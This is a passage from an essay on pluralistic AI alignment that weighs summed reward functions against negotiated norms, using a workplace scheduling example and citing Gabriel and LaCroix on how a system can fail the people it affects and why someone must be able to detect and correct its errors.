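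A defender of weighted sums can reply that norms also have to settle trade-offs. The rule about holy days doesn't cover what happens if the auditors can come only on a Saturday or if sixty workers ask to be excused, and it doesn't settle whether the painter's Saturdays count. A vague norm can hide a conflict that a sum would have made explicit. Gabriel acknowledges a version of this problem, citing a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found broad agreement on principles such as fairness but substantial disagreement about what they meant and how to apply them.

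Norms don't remove trade-offs, as the reply says, but they reduce the number of comparisons people need to make. Adding up reward functions requires weighing every worker's interests against every other's on every matter. A negotiated rule settles a few conflicts that people can foresee, and the workers bound by it can help negotiate it. For conflicts that no rule covers, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests following the norms that people would have agreed to if they had bargained. To predict that agreement, a program would probably have to estimate how much each side stood to lose, which brings back part of the problem of comparing people. Where a decision hardly affects others, each person can use a separate system.

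Even a fair agreement may not be enough. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment as a matter of governance and asks whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". He identifies three sources of failure: the machine's objective may not match what people want, people may not be able to see what the machine is doing, and the people it affects may want different things. Agreeing on a fair procedure mainly helps with the third. The firm's program might still use a log that leaves out promises, or misapply the rule about holy days without any worker being able to detect it. When the program puts a worker who keeps Saturday holy on the Saturday rota, the agreed rule protects that worker only if someone can find the error and has the authority to change the rota.
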